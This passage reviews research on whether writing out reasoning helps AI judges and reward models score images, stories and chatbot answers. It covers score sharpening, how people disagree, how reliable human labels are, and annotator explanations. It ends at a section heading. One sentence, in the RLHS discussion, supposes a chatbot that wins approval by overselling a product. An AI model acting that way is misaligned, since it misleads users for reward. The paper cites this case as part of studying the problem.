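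Before training, the same model agreed with people on only 31.8% of comparisons, partly because it often gave several pictures the same score, which counted as a mistake. Training therefore greatly improved agreement, but having the trained model write out its reasoning made almost no difference. If removing a written explanation barely changes the scores, the explanation is weak evidence of how the judge reached them.

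In *Guiding Perception-Reasoning Closer to Human in Blind Image Quality Assessment*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the scores models gave when shown pictures with those they gave when given only captions. Two earlier models, including one trained by reinforcement learning, gave inconsistent scores, which is another sign that image scores don't depend only on what a judge can put into words.

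Reasoning could still have been useful during training. Having to describe twisted window frames might teach a model to detect them, and it could then keep detecting them without writing anything. To test this, researchers would need to train a second judge on the same pictures without reasoning, which Song and colleagues don't report doing.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, come closer. They started with UnifiedReward and trained one version to reason and another to answer directly. They also tested the reasoning version with its reasoning skipped. The table shows accuracy at predicting which generated image or video people preferred. It also shows accuracy at picking the better of two answers about a picture when the worse one contained a hallucination, such as an object that isn't there.

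| Version of the judge | Preferred image | Preferred video | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.9% | 77.2% | 58.1% |
| Trained and tested without reasoning | 71.3% | 78.4% | 59.1% |
| Trained with reasoning, tested without | 71.9% | 81.6% | 70.5% |
| Trained and tested with reasoning | 72.5% | 82.3% | 72.7% |

On hallucinations, the reasoning version scored 11.4 points higher than the direct version even without writing out its reasoning, and writing it out added another 2.2 points. This supports the idea that practice at reasoning can teach a judge what to look for. On image preferences, practice at reasoning and writing the reasoning out each added only 0.6 points. The gains on videos fell in between on this test, but on a second video test all four versions scored within 1.2 points of one another.

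The comparison probably overstates the benefit of training with reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the reasoning version was trained to imitate GPT-4o's explanations and then its own successful ones, while the direct version had only the reinforcement learning. Imitating GPT-4o lowered accuracy on image preferences from 70.9% to 68.6%, but the later stages raised it above its starting level. Rewarding correct verdicts after imitation also improved the judges of stories.

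### Matching a description and being beautiful

People who choose between two generated images often judge both how well each image matches the prompt and how good it looks. If the prompt asked for three red cups on a blue table, anyone can check the number of cups and the colours, but there is no similar check for which picture is more beautiful. A benchmark that records only the preferred image doesn't separate the two judgments, so if reasoning improves an AI judge's score, the gain could come entirely from checking the images against the prompt more accurately.

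Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, show that a model can be good at checking whether an image matches a description but poor at predicting which images people prefer. To test checking on its own, they gave a model one image and two descriptions, only one of them correct. Both descriptions refer to the same image, so its beauty can't affect the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, picked the right description 89.4% of the time. It correctly predicted which of two images people preferred only 56.6% of the time, not far above guessing.

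HPSv3 is a scalar reward model made by training that same model on human preferences. This training raised its accuracy at predicting people's choices by 10.2 points to 66.8%, but lowered its accuracy at picking the right description of a picture by 12.9 points to 76.5%. Su and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off in their reward model by adding pairs of descriptions to its training data.

None of these tests involved written reasoning, but they suggest why it might help with one part of the task and not the other. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that handle both images and text, found that thinking helped more with problems that have verifiable answers than with open-ended ones. Smaller models gained the most, and larger ones gained little. In one of the two model families compared, thinking could be turned on or off without changing anything else about the model.

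Judging each quality separately may work especially poorly for questions of taste. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that language models matched people's overall ratings of images well, but struggled to judge style, aesthetics and whether bodies were drawn correctly, which people judge easily. Individual qualities also affected the models' overall ratings differently than they affected people's. A judge that scores each quality in its reasoning and adds up the scores could therefore replace a fairly good overall impression with several poor judgments.

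A better test of taste would reverse Su and colleagues' method by using pairs of images that match their description equally well and have no obvious flaws, so that they differ only in appeal. None of these studies tested a judge on such pairs both with and without reasoning.

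## Does reasoning hide close calls and disagreement among people?

Reasoning usually makes an AI judge's verdict look more certain, which can hide that two answers were nearly equal. In tests of models from 2024, small judges that gave scores also lost several points of accuracy when they reasoned, while GPT-4o, a much stronger model, lost very little. The evidence on disagreement among people is mixed. Asking an ordinary chat model to reason tends to help it predict how divided people will be, but models trained to reason about problems with checkable answers are worse at this.

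Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure certainty, because a judge gets the same credit for picking the right answer with 51% confidence as with 99%. Certainty still matters when developers use the judge to train a model. If people split 55 to 45 over one pair of answers and 95 to 5 over another, a judge that is certain about both will give the model an equally strong training signal on each.

### How a line of reasoning settles a score

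Suppose a direct judge scores two stories from 1 to 9. For story A, it puts a probability of 0.6 on a score of 7 and 0.4 on 8. For story B, it puts 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 6. A developer can take the most likely score, which is 7 for both stories, so they tie. Or the developer can take the mean, weighting each score by its probability:

A = 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4

B = 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6

The means show that the judge slightly prefers A. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that keeping only the most likely score loses information, because very different sets of probabilities can share the same most likely score.

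Now suppose the judge reasons before scoring story A. It might write that the middle drags and then put nearly all its probability on 7, or praise the ending and put nearly all of it on 8. This concentration of probability on one score is called sharpening. If 60% of the judge's possible chains of thought lead to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the judge is as undecided as before, but no single chain shows it. The mean no longer helps much, because after any one chain it is almost the same as the most likely score.

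If the same happens with story B, and the developer runs one randomly chosen chain for each story, the two will tie 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and A will win the other 64%. If the judge always writes the most probable next word, it may give both stories a 7 every time. Averaging five chains per story would nearly eliminate ties, which would happen only if all ten chains gave a 7 (about 0.6% of the time).

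The example assumes that reasoning gives the judge no new information. If the judge finds a calculation error in an answer, it should become more certain. Sharpening is harmful when the judge becomes certain because of which remark it happened to make first.

### What sharpening costs in accuracy

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four LLM judges on RewardBench and on MT-Bench pairs where the human raters agreed unanimously. Each judge either wrote a short explanation first or answered directly. With some prompts, the judges scored each answer from 1 to 9, and with others they chose the better answer. A tie counted as half right.

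Reasoning narrowed the spread of probabilities in every case measured. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately, the standard deviation of its probabilities averaged about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.5.

When the researchers used mean scores, direct judging was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons, which covered four judges, two ways of asking for scores, and five sets of pairs. The table shows accuracy on all of RewardBench. The scoring columns use the mean score, and the other columns use the average of the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers.

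| Judge | Scores each answer, direct | Scores each answer, reasoning | Names the winner, direct | Names the winner, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.4% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 72.7% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 63.8% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.8% | 69.7% |

When the judges scored answers separately, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average if the researchers used the mean, but by only 1.4 points if they used the most likely score. We would expect this if reasoning lowers accuracy mainly by destroying the information in the spread of scores. Ties provide further evidence. Without reasoning, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 69% of those. With reasoning, 27% tied, and the mean was right in only 60% of those.

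Sharpening can't fully account for the lost accuracy, though, because GPT-4o's probabilities narrowed more than Llama's, yet it lost only 0.6 points while Llama lost 6.6. The smaller models probably also wrote worse explanations. On maths and code, where reasoning usually helps most, Llama fell from 81.9% to 70.2% when it explained itself before scoring. Jayarao and colleagues found a 19-point gain on such items for a small Qwen3 model that had learned to reason at length. A judge that writes only a short explanation may commit to a score without properly checking the answer.

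The small models did much worse without reasoning when they had to name the winner. On MT-Bench, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so it must have been systematically choosing the wrong answer, perhaps because it misread the required format. Prometheus had also been trained to write feedback before its verdicts, so answering directly departed from its training. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models need intermediate steps to compare two answers, and that the benefit of those steps outweighs the information lost through reasoning. Even so, all three small models did best on RewardBench when they scored the answers without reasoning.

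*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which tested how consistent judges are, found a similar difference between weak and strong models. Removing explanations generally made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, it made weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly.

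Sharpening also makes position bias harder to correct. Suppose a judge that answers without reasoning gives story A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Averaging the two to correct for order gives 0.6, so the judge still favours A. If reasoning pushes those probabilities to nearly 1 and nearly 0, the average is close to 0.5 and the preference disappears. Wang and colleagues found that such large reversals were more common with reasoning.

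They used one prompt per format and one chain of thought per judgment, so they didn't test whether averaging several chains would have recovered the losses.

### A judge's doubts and people's disagreements

An AI judge's uncertainty is only a rough guide to how much people disagree. The judge may be unsure which of two stories is better even if nearly everyone prefers the same one, or it may be confident that only 60% of readers prefer one of them.

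Wang and colleagues treated each judge's output as a prediction of how people's votes had split, and measured the squared error on all 1,814 MT-Bench pairs, including those without a unanimous winner. If 60% of people preferred A, a judge that predicted 60% would have an error of 0, while one that predicted 100% would have an error of 0.16, although both picked the same winner. When GPT-4o scored answers separately, its average error was 0.097 without reasoning and 0.115 with it. When it named the winner, the errors were 0.101 and 0.136. Without reasoning, Llama's error was also lower when it gave scores, but slightly higher when it named the winner.

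GPT-4o's uncertainty was only weakly related to people's disagreement with or without reasoning, and reasoning seems to have weakened the relationship. When GPT-4o named the winner, the rank correlation between the two was 0.27 without reasoning and 0.19 with it.

### Asking a model to predict the disagreement

A developer can also ask a model directly how people will split. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the share of annotators (people who label data) who would give an item a positive label. The items came from one set of posts labelled for hate speech, three labelled for emotions, and HelpSteer2, which records several people's preferences about the helpfulness of chatbot responses. The researchers cite Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's experiments on inconsistent preferences as one reason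 to suspect that reasoning might do harm.

They used two measures. For the first, variance correlation, they calculated p(1 − p) for each item, where p is the share of people who gave the positive label. This is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when people split evenly. They then correlated the predicted values with the actual ones, so a high score means that the model predicts well which items divide people. The second measure, distributional alignment, is the average gap between the predicted share and the actual share, so lower is better.

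A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose 60% of people label one post as hateful and 90% label another as hateful, but the model predicts 40% and 10%. Its values of p(1 − p) are exactly right, at 0.24 and 0.09, even though it gets the majority wrong both times. The mistake shows up in the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, which is 0.5.

The study compared five reasoning models with five ordinary chat models built from the same or closely related base models. It tested the chat models both with and without a prompt to reason. The largest reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, learned through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The other four learned to imitate R1's reasoning.

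On items where people were closely divided, the reasoning models predicted the split better than the chat models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Prompting the chat models to reason improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models did better on the average gap in 62% of comparisons, but they did not do better on variance correlation.

Ni and colleagues also forced four of the reasoning models to think longer by replacing the marker that ends their thinking with "Wait". Doing this once improved predictions on the divided items in 60% of comparisons, and doing it twice improved them in 57.5%. Neither result was statistically significant.

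### How divided are people over chatbot answers?

HelpSteer2 is the most relevant of these datasets to AI judges. The table shows averages over the five model sizes, with no labelled examples in the prompt.

| Models | Variance correlation, random items | Average gap, random items | Average gap, divided items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, direct | 0.143 | 0.254 | 0.233 |
| Chat models, reasoning | 0.177 | 0.250 | 0.207 |
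| Reasoning models | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.222 |

The averages for items people disagreed on come from the study's results for individual models, because its summary table appears to swap the results for HelpSteer2 and the hate-speech data.

Reasoning helped the chat models a little on every measure. Compared with chat models that reasoned, the reasoning models did worse on variance correlation and on divided items, but marginally better on the average gap for random items. On divided items, they did slightly better than chat models that answered directly. This suggests that how a model learned to reason matters more than whether it reasons. When the prompt included five labelled examples, all three groups did worse, and their average gaps on divided items ranged only from 0.279 to 0.286.

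Even the best of these predictions were poor. On every divided item, between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority, so a program that always predicted a 50/50 split would be wrong by at most 0.167. On the divided HelpSteer2 items, it would have beaten every language model tested. A model can therefore score well on this part of the test by predicting disagreement everywhere, even if it can't tell which answers will divide people. Variance correlation on the random items is a better test of that ability, and the highest score any model reached on HelpSteer2 was 0.230.

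Much of the difference between reasoning and chat models may come from chat models' tendency to predict more disagreement. Ni and colleagues read 40 hate-speech items on which DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 made very different predictions. V3 predicted more disagreement in 87.5% of the cases they analysed. R1's predictions tended to rest on every annotator applying the written guidelines in the same way, while V3's took into account how people from different backgrounds might react. The researchers suggest that training on maths and code, where there is one right answer, encourages R1's approach.

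Reasoning also made the chat models slightly worse at predicting the majority's preference on HelpSteer2. Their average F1 score, a measure of correct classification that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.718 to 0.677. But they became better at predicting disagreement, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

### Results from newer reasoning models

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven openly available reasoning models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The models interpreted short texts, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, which shows disagreement much better than the handful of labels per item in most datasets. The researchers compared these labels with the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers before and after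 reasoning.

Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human labels in 19 of 21 comparisons, which counts against the idea that it always hides disagreement. Sometimes this happened even though the model became less accurate at picking the most common human answer. On one set of items, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, while its distance from the full set of human labels fell from 0.093 to 0.080 (0 would be a perfect match).

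The comparison may make reasoning look more helpful than it is, because these models normally reason before they answer and may be unusually bad at answering without it. On the same items, gpt-oss picked the most common answer 43.7% of the time before reasoning and 67.2% afterwards. The probabilities also depend on how researchers convert a network's raw outputs, but Chen and colleagues report that a more standard conversion supported their main conclusions.

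To test what the reasoning text contributes, researchers gave each model chains of thought written by the others. On the first set of items, 99% of the variation in accuracy depended on which model wrote the text, and almost none on which model read it. For the distance between the models' answer probabilities and the human labels, 83% of the variation depended on the reader and 9% on the text. The chain of thought therefore largely determined which answer a model ranked first, but had little influence on how the model divided the remaining probability.

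Most of the text's influence on the top answer came near the end. The text accounted for 65% of the variation in accuracy after the models had read nine-tenths of the reasoning, and over 99% after they had read all of it. Chains of thought often end by stating a conclusion, which the models then followed. It is unclear whether the same happens with preferences, because these items ask what a text means rather than which text people like.

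### Keeping the uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to use the mean score instead of the most likely one. It helps even after reasoning, because some uncertainty usually remains. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it raised Llama's accuracy with reasoning from 69.6% to 72.7%. But it requires the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models don't always provide.

Averaging over several chains of thought works without those probabilities. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, had Qwen3-32B reason about how annotators would label items for qualities such as sarcasm and irony, then guess how their labels would split. Averaging ten guesses reduced the error by about 8–9% on all four datasets.

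The researchers also had another model score each step of the reasoning, then kept the guess with the best-scored reasoning. This did no better than taking a single guess. The ten guesses usually included a much better one (on three of the datasets, the closest had about half the usual error), but the scores didn't help to identify it. Choosing the best-scored reasoning works in maths, where a bad step often leads to a wrong answer. In an argument about sarcasm, every step can be sensible and the estimate of how many people would agree with the conclusion can still be wrong.

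To predict disagreement, it seems better to ask a model what share of people would disagree than to infer that share from repeated verdicts. Ni and colleagues tried both methods, and asking for the share gave better predictions on 98.3% of comparisons involving items that divided people. A model asked ten times for the majority's view may give the same answer every time, even if it would estimate that 40% of people disagree.

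### Training a judge on the size of its errors

Developers can also change how a reasoning judge learns to score. In ordinary training, the penalty depends only on the probability the judge gives to the correct score. If the correct score is 5, a judge that puts half its probability on 5 and half on 4 receives the same penalty as one that puts half on 5 and half on 1, although the second judge is much further off.

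In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) trained judges to write reasoning and penalized them by the squared difference between their mean score and the correct score. In the example, the first judge's mean of 4.5 gives a penalty of 0.25, and the second judge's mean of 3 gives a penalty of 4.

TRACT trains a judge in two stages. The judge first learns from reasoning written by GPT-4. It then writes its own reasoning for the training examples, the researchers attach the original correct scores, and a fresh copy of the starting model learns from the result. The first-stage judge learns to score from GPT-4's reasoning but later has to score from its own, which is quite different, and the second stage corrects this mismatch. On the training examples, the first-stage judge's typical error was 0.12 points with GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 with its own. After the second stage, the new judge's error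 was 0.45 with either the reasoning it had trained on or new reasoning of its own.

The table shows the correlation between a Mistral model's scores and the reference scores after different kinds of training, averaged over four tests.

| Training | Reasons first? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.488 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.557 |
| Squared error | No | 0.623 |
| Squared error, GPT-4's reasoning only | Yes | 0.556 |
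| TRACT | Yes | 0.650 |

Most of the improvement came from training the judge on the size of its errors. Reasoning added 0.027 to the correlation when the judge learned from its own reasoning, but made the judge worse when it learned only from GPT-4's reasoning. This supports the suspicion that LitBench's reasoning judge did badly because it learned by imitating GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4 produced TRACT's training scores and some of the reference scores, so the correlations partly measure agreement with GPT-4.

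*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for the right score and 0 for any other, two chains of thought that both end in a 5 earn the same reward, even if one leaves the judge more certain. REAL instead rewards a chain for how close the mean score is to the correct one, and adds a reward for putting more probability on the correct score. With Mistral, the average correlation was 0.632 for TRACT, 0.641 after adding reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, and 0.679 for REAL. REAL also beat both methods with Qwen3-8B.

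Averaging the scores from ten of REAL's chains of thought raised the correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681. Chiang and colleagues found that TRACT did about as well with one chain as with five, whereas an ordinary reasoning judge improved with more. The scores from judges trained this way seem to depend much less on which chain of thought they generate.

TRACT and REAL can preserve close calls, but they don't show how much people disagree. If half of readers give a story 1 and half give it 9, the average is 5, the same as if everyone had given it 5. Predicting disagreement requires training on how people's labels split. Ni and colleagues trained two small language models this way. On hate speech, the better one reached a variance correlation of 0.554, compared with 0.461 for the best large model. On HelpSteer2, where it had 1,250 training examples instead of 2,000, it reached only 0.020. Disagreement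 about chatbot answers may be harder to predict, or learning to predict it may take many more examples labelled by several people.

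## Can a reasoning judge be right when it disagrees with the human label?

A reasoning judge can be right when it disagrees with the human label if the labeller made a mistake, or if the label records something other than what the judge is meant to predict. But better reasons alone don't make the judge right. If it is meant to predict which story people enjoy, and they enjoy the one with the clumsy plot, a judge that picks the other story is wrong, however good its argument is.

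### What is a human label for?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that human labels can play in training a model. They may extend the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may be evidence about a fact or about what a community prefers. Or they may carry authority, because a representative group has the standing to decide how a model should behave.

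The answer depends on which of these roles the labels play. Designers who use labels to extend their own views can overrule any label they disagree with. If the labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether a proof is valid, a judge that finds an error the labeller missed is right. If they are evidence about what a community prefers, each label is like one response to a poll. The judge can disagree with one person and still predict the majority correctly, but its reasons don't change what the majority prefers. If the labels carry authority, the group's choice stands even when the judge has better reasons, as an election result does.

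Coyne recommends splitting the labelling into separate questions and deciding which role applies to each. For example, whether a story follows its prompt could be a question of fact, unlike which story people prefer.

The main studies of people and of AI judges have mostly used different standards.

| Standard | Experiments on people | Tests of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Choice or vote on the spot | The poster each student took home | Upvotes in LitBench, choices of images in Pick-a-Pic |
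| Trained raters' scores | – | WritingPreferenceBench, ratings of pictures' creativity |
| Expert opinion | The magazine's ranking of jams | Screenwriters' choices between story continuations |
| Satisfaction weeks later | Telephone calls about the posters | – |
| Checkable answer or outcome | Basketball results | Maths, code and factual questions |
| Choice after reflection | – | – |

The best-known studies finding that giving reasons harms people's preferences judged those preferences against expert opinion or people's later satisfaction with their choices. Most tests of AI judges on matters of taste use human votes or ratings instead. A reasoning judge that predicts votes badly therefore hasn't shown the same failing as the students who gave reasons before choosing a poster and later regretted their choice.

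A result could even reverse between standards. Suppose a judge had predicted that every student in the poster experiment would take a painting. It would have been wrong about the eight students who gave reasons and took a humorous poster, but they seemed the least satisfied later, so the judge's mistakes might have been good advice. (With so few students, this is an illustration more than a finding.)

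### Whose preferences?

Changing the readers can also reverse a result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts training and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by people and by language models. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing for its quality (odds ratio 0.13, where 1 means no preference), while the general readers preferred the AI writing (odds ratio 1.82). A judge that always chose the AI excerpt would be right slightly more often than not by the general readers' labels and usually wrong by the trained readers' labels.

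The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.08 for writing quality (where 0 is chance). It is therefore easier to build a judge that predicts experts well, but its accuracy with experts is weak evidence of what most people enjoy. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that a group of mostly lay readers prioritized readability and rich language, and argues that such differences between readers explain why earlier studies of AI fiction reached conflicting verdicts.

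AI judges may disagree with experts because they give too much credit for stating things explicitly. In *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a language model analysed collections of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One version worked through set steps, such as identifying hidden assumptions and missing information, while the other wrote its analysis in a single pass. AI judges running on Claude Opus 4.6 favoured the structured version by 15.6% to 32.0%, and judges from two other developers also favoured it. Without scoring criteria, AI judges still chose it 96.2% of the time.

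Four experts compared the two versions without knowing which was which. Two preferred the single-pass analysis because it was more concrete and more disciplined about facts, one preferred the structured analysis for its depth, and one saw no meaningful difference. According to the AI judges, the structured version's best feature was that it made assumptions explicit, but the experts who preferred the single-pass version thought those assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

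Four people are too few to show what experts generally prefer, and a newcomer to hand surgery might be glad to have the obvious stated. The study also varied how the analyses were written, not whether the judges reasoned. But it illustrates how a judge could reward an easily identified quality when the people it stands in for want something else.

### Would people agree with the judge if they thought about it?

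A defender of the reasoning judge could say that it predicts what people would choose after reflection, and that this is a better standard than a hasty vote. Wilson and colleagues accept part of this argument, suggesting that examining one's reasons could help people change unwelcome reactions, such as racial prejudice.

Votes on chatbot answers seem to reward some qualities that people might not endorse. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the answers they rewarded. Length carried more weight than any other feature, although the survey of priorities didn't include it. If people pick long answers because length looks like effort, a judge that ignores the padding may serve them better. However, 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed response at least once, and only 7% asked for a shorter or more concise one, so many of them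 may want the detail.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a standard called reflective endorsement, which is met if a person still supports what happened when they look back on it with the preferences they have by then. *RLHS* (2025) offers a way to approximate this in training. After a shopper takes a chatbot's advice, a model simulates whether the product meets the shopper's needs. The shopper, or another AI standing in for one, rates the advice only after seeing the simulated outcome. A chatbot that wins approval by overselling a product would lose that approval once the outcome is known.

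Unlike a chain of thought, hindsight adds information about what happened. Reasoning longer about two stories gives a judge no information about how readers felt after finishing them.

A judge that reasons from the priorities people report could also predict their choices badly, even if everyone endorses those priorities. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people ranked urgency as the most important influence on whether they wanted help with writing, but urgency had almost no relationship with their choices. People mentioned urgency in 66% of their accounts afterwards, compared with 20.3% of the justifications they gave at the time. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* also found that stated priorities added no detectable information about how much weight people gave to length once the analysis included their specific comments on responses.

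The defence would be stronger if someone collected people's choices after reflection and showed that the judge predicts those better than it predicts quick votes. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is a step toward this. It uses a language model to guide people through a dialogue about their values, and it cites consumer research in which thinking about trade-offs made people's stated preferences more stable. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis found the opposite when they asked people to look for clear reasons, so the effect probably depends on the kind of reflection. Until researchers collect such choices, nobody can test whether a judge predicts what people would want on reflection, and any wrong prediction could be excused by saying that it does.

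### What do unreliable labels do to a judge's score?

Even with an agreed standard, some labels will be wrong because people misread, get tired or click the wrong button. Let r be the reliability of the labels, meaning the probability that a label names the answer that really is better by the chosen standard. Let a be the judge's true accuracy. The judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent:

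measured accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r) = (1 − r) + a(2r − 1)

With r = 0.8, this becomes 0.2 + 0.6a, so a perfect judge would score only 80%. A judge that is truly right 90% of the time would score 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 68%. A six-point drop in the score therefore reflects a ten-point drop in true accuracy.

LitBench's reasoning judge scored 72%, six points below its best scalar model at 78%. If the upvote labels were correct 80% of the time, and the judges' errors were independent of the label errors, the true accuracies would be about 87% and 97%. Label accuracy could hardly be much lower than 80%, because no judge can score above it under the same assumption, and a later judge reached 80.7% on the same benchmark. The reasoning judge's true deficit would therefore be between six and ten points.

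Random errors in the labels can hide a difference between two judges, but they can't make the worse judge score higher on average as long as the labels are right more than half the time. For that to happen, the worse judge must share some of the labels' errors. Suppose labellers compare 100 pairs and pick the worse answer in 20 of them because it is longer. A direct judge trained on similar labels also learns to prefer longer answers and makes the same 20 mistakes, so it scores 100% against the labels, although its true accuracy is 80%. A reasoning judge that gets all 100 pairs right scores 80%.

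Training on human labels makes shared errors like these more likely, so tests that use the same kind of label may overstate the accuracy of judges trained on it. LitBench ruled out a shared bias toward length by balancing the lengths of winning and losing stories, but upvotes may have other biases. The argument also holds only if choosing the longer answer was a mistake, because if people like longer answers, the direct judge was right.

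### How reliable are labels for stories and jokes?

Readers often disagree so much about stories that one reader's vote is almost useless as a label. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of stories written by language models. Any two of them preferred the same story in only 51.9% of pairs, barely more than chance.

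Averaging the judgments of five readers raised reliability only to about 0.27, on a scale where 1 would mean that another five readers would give the same results. Reaching 0.8 would take about 54 readers per pair, by the usual formula for averaging raters. In an earlier study, which included much weaker stories, reliability was 0.60.

The readers seem to have chosen carefully, despite their low agreement. Their median times ranged from about two to seven minutes per pair, and all seven agreed on a few pairs where one story was clearly better. Most readers' overall choices also matched their own ratings on at least one quality fairly well, but some relied more on how engaging and authentic a story was, while others gave weight to nearly every quality. With only seven readers, these patterns are tentative, but they suggest that many labels recorded real preferences that other readers didn't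 share.

The AI judges in that study favoured the reasoning models' stories far more than readers did. The judges may have been right, with the difference due to noise in the readers' votes. Suppose every pair had one better story and each reader picked it with probability r. Two readers would then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², so their 51.9% agreement implies that r is about 0.6. The judges chose GPT-5's story over GPT-4o's every time, so if they were always right, GPT-5 should have received about 60% of readers' votes. It received 60.0% at one reasoning setting and 62.9% at the other.

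The same calculation is evidence against the judges on the other pairs. They preferred DeepSeek-R1's story to DeepSeek-V3's in 19 of 20 cases, so by this calculation R1 should have received about 59% of the votes. It received 42.9% (confidence interval 27.4% to 57.5%). Noise could therefore explain the judges' disagreement with readers about GPT-5, but probably not about R1. The GPT-5 result would also be the same if 60% of readers firmly liked that model's style and 40% firmly disliked it.

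Jokes seem just as hard to label. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) had three people compare 60 pairs of jokes, and reports agreement on 31.7% of them. If agreement means that all three chose the same joke, random guessing would produce it 25% of the time. The paper's AI judge matched the human consensus on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%). A judge that guessed would do at least that well about one time in eight, though the paper describes the result as well above chance. A test with so few pairs and such unreliable labels can't distinguish a good judge of humour from a poor one.

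*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check whether a label records a preference at all before asking how to combine labels. A rater may have no opinion and answer because the form requires it, or make one up on the spot from whatever stands out. A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded, and it should predict what the person does. In a collection of harm ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's classification for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any raters would reverse some close majorities by chance, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, so averaging over more raters would not correct it.

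### Do people give better labels when they explain or take longer?

Asking for evidence can make factual labels much more accurate. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) had online workers judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers only rated the page, while others also had to copy two or three sentences from it to support their rating. Individual workers' ratings matched the expert answer 65% of the time without the excerpt and 80% with it. The researchers ignored the excerpts in this comparison, so the improvement came from having to provide one. Experienced workers took 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without it.

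An improvement of that size would double the measured difference between two AI judges. By the formula above, a true difference of ten points would appear as three points with labels that are 65% reliable and six points with labels that are 80% reliable.

Copying an excerpt sends the worker back to the page to look for evidence, which explaining why one likes a painting does not. It also makes careless clicking harder. Both tasks paid the same, so some careless workers may have avoided the one that required more effort. *ER-Test* (2022) removed workers who gave low-effort responses, and found agreement of 0.74 among people who only gave labels and 0.70 among those who also marked their reasons. Explanations may therefore help mainly by deterring or exposing carelessness, and add little once the careless workers are gone.

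Giving people more time doesn't reliably help either. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) found that limiting the time people had to judge a document improved their agreement with expert assessors, with the best results at 25–30 seconds. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed about. This evidence is weaker because nobody controlled how long they took, and harder tweets may have needed more time.

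An explanation is also poor evidence that a label is right. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and justify their choices. On some trials, the justification page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and many praised features of the rejected answer. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so some people may have had a real preference and forgotten which answer it was for. Still, a developer reading those justifications would have found sensible reasons for the wrong label.

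None of these experiments tested whether giving reasons changes which story or picture people prefer, as it seems to have in the poster experiment. A developer who asks annotators to justify every label may therefore get more accurate answers to factual questions but a less accurate record of what people enjoy.

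## Which judgments are most at risk, and when should a judge reason?

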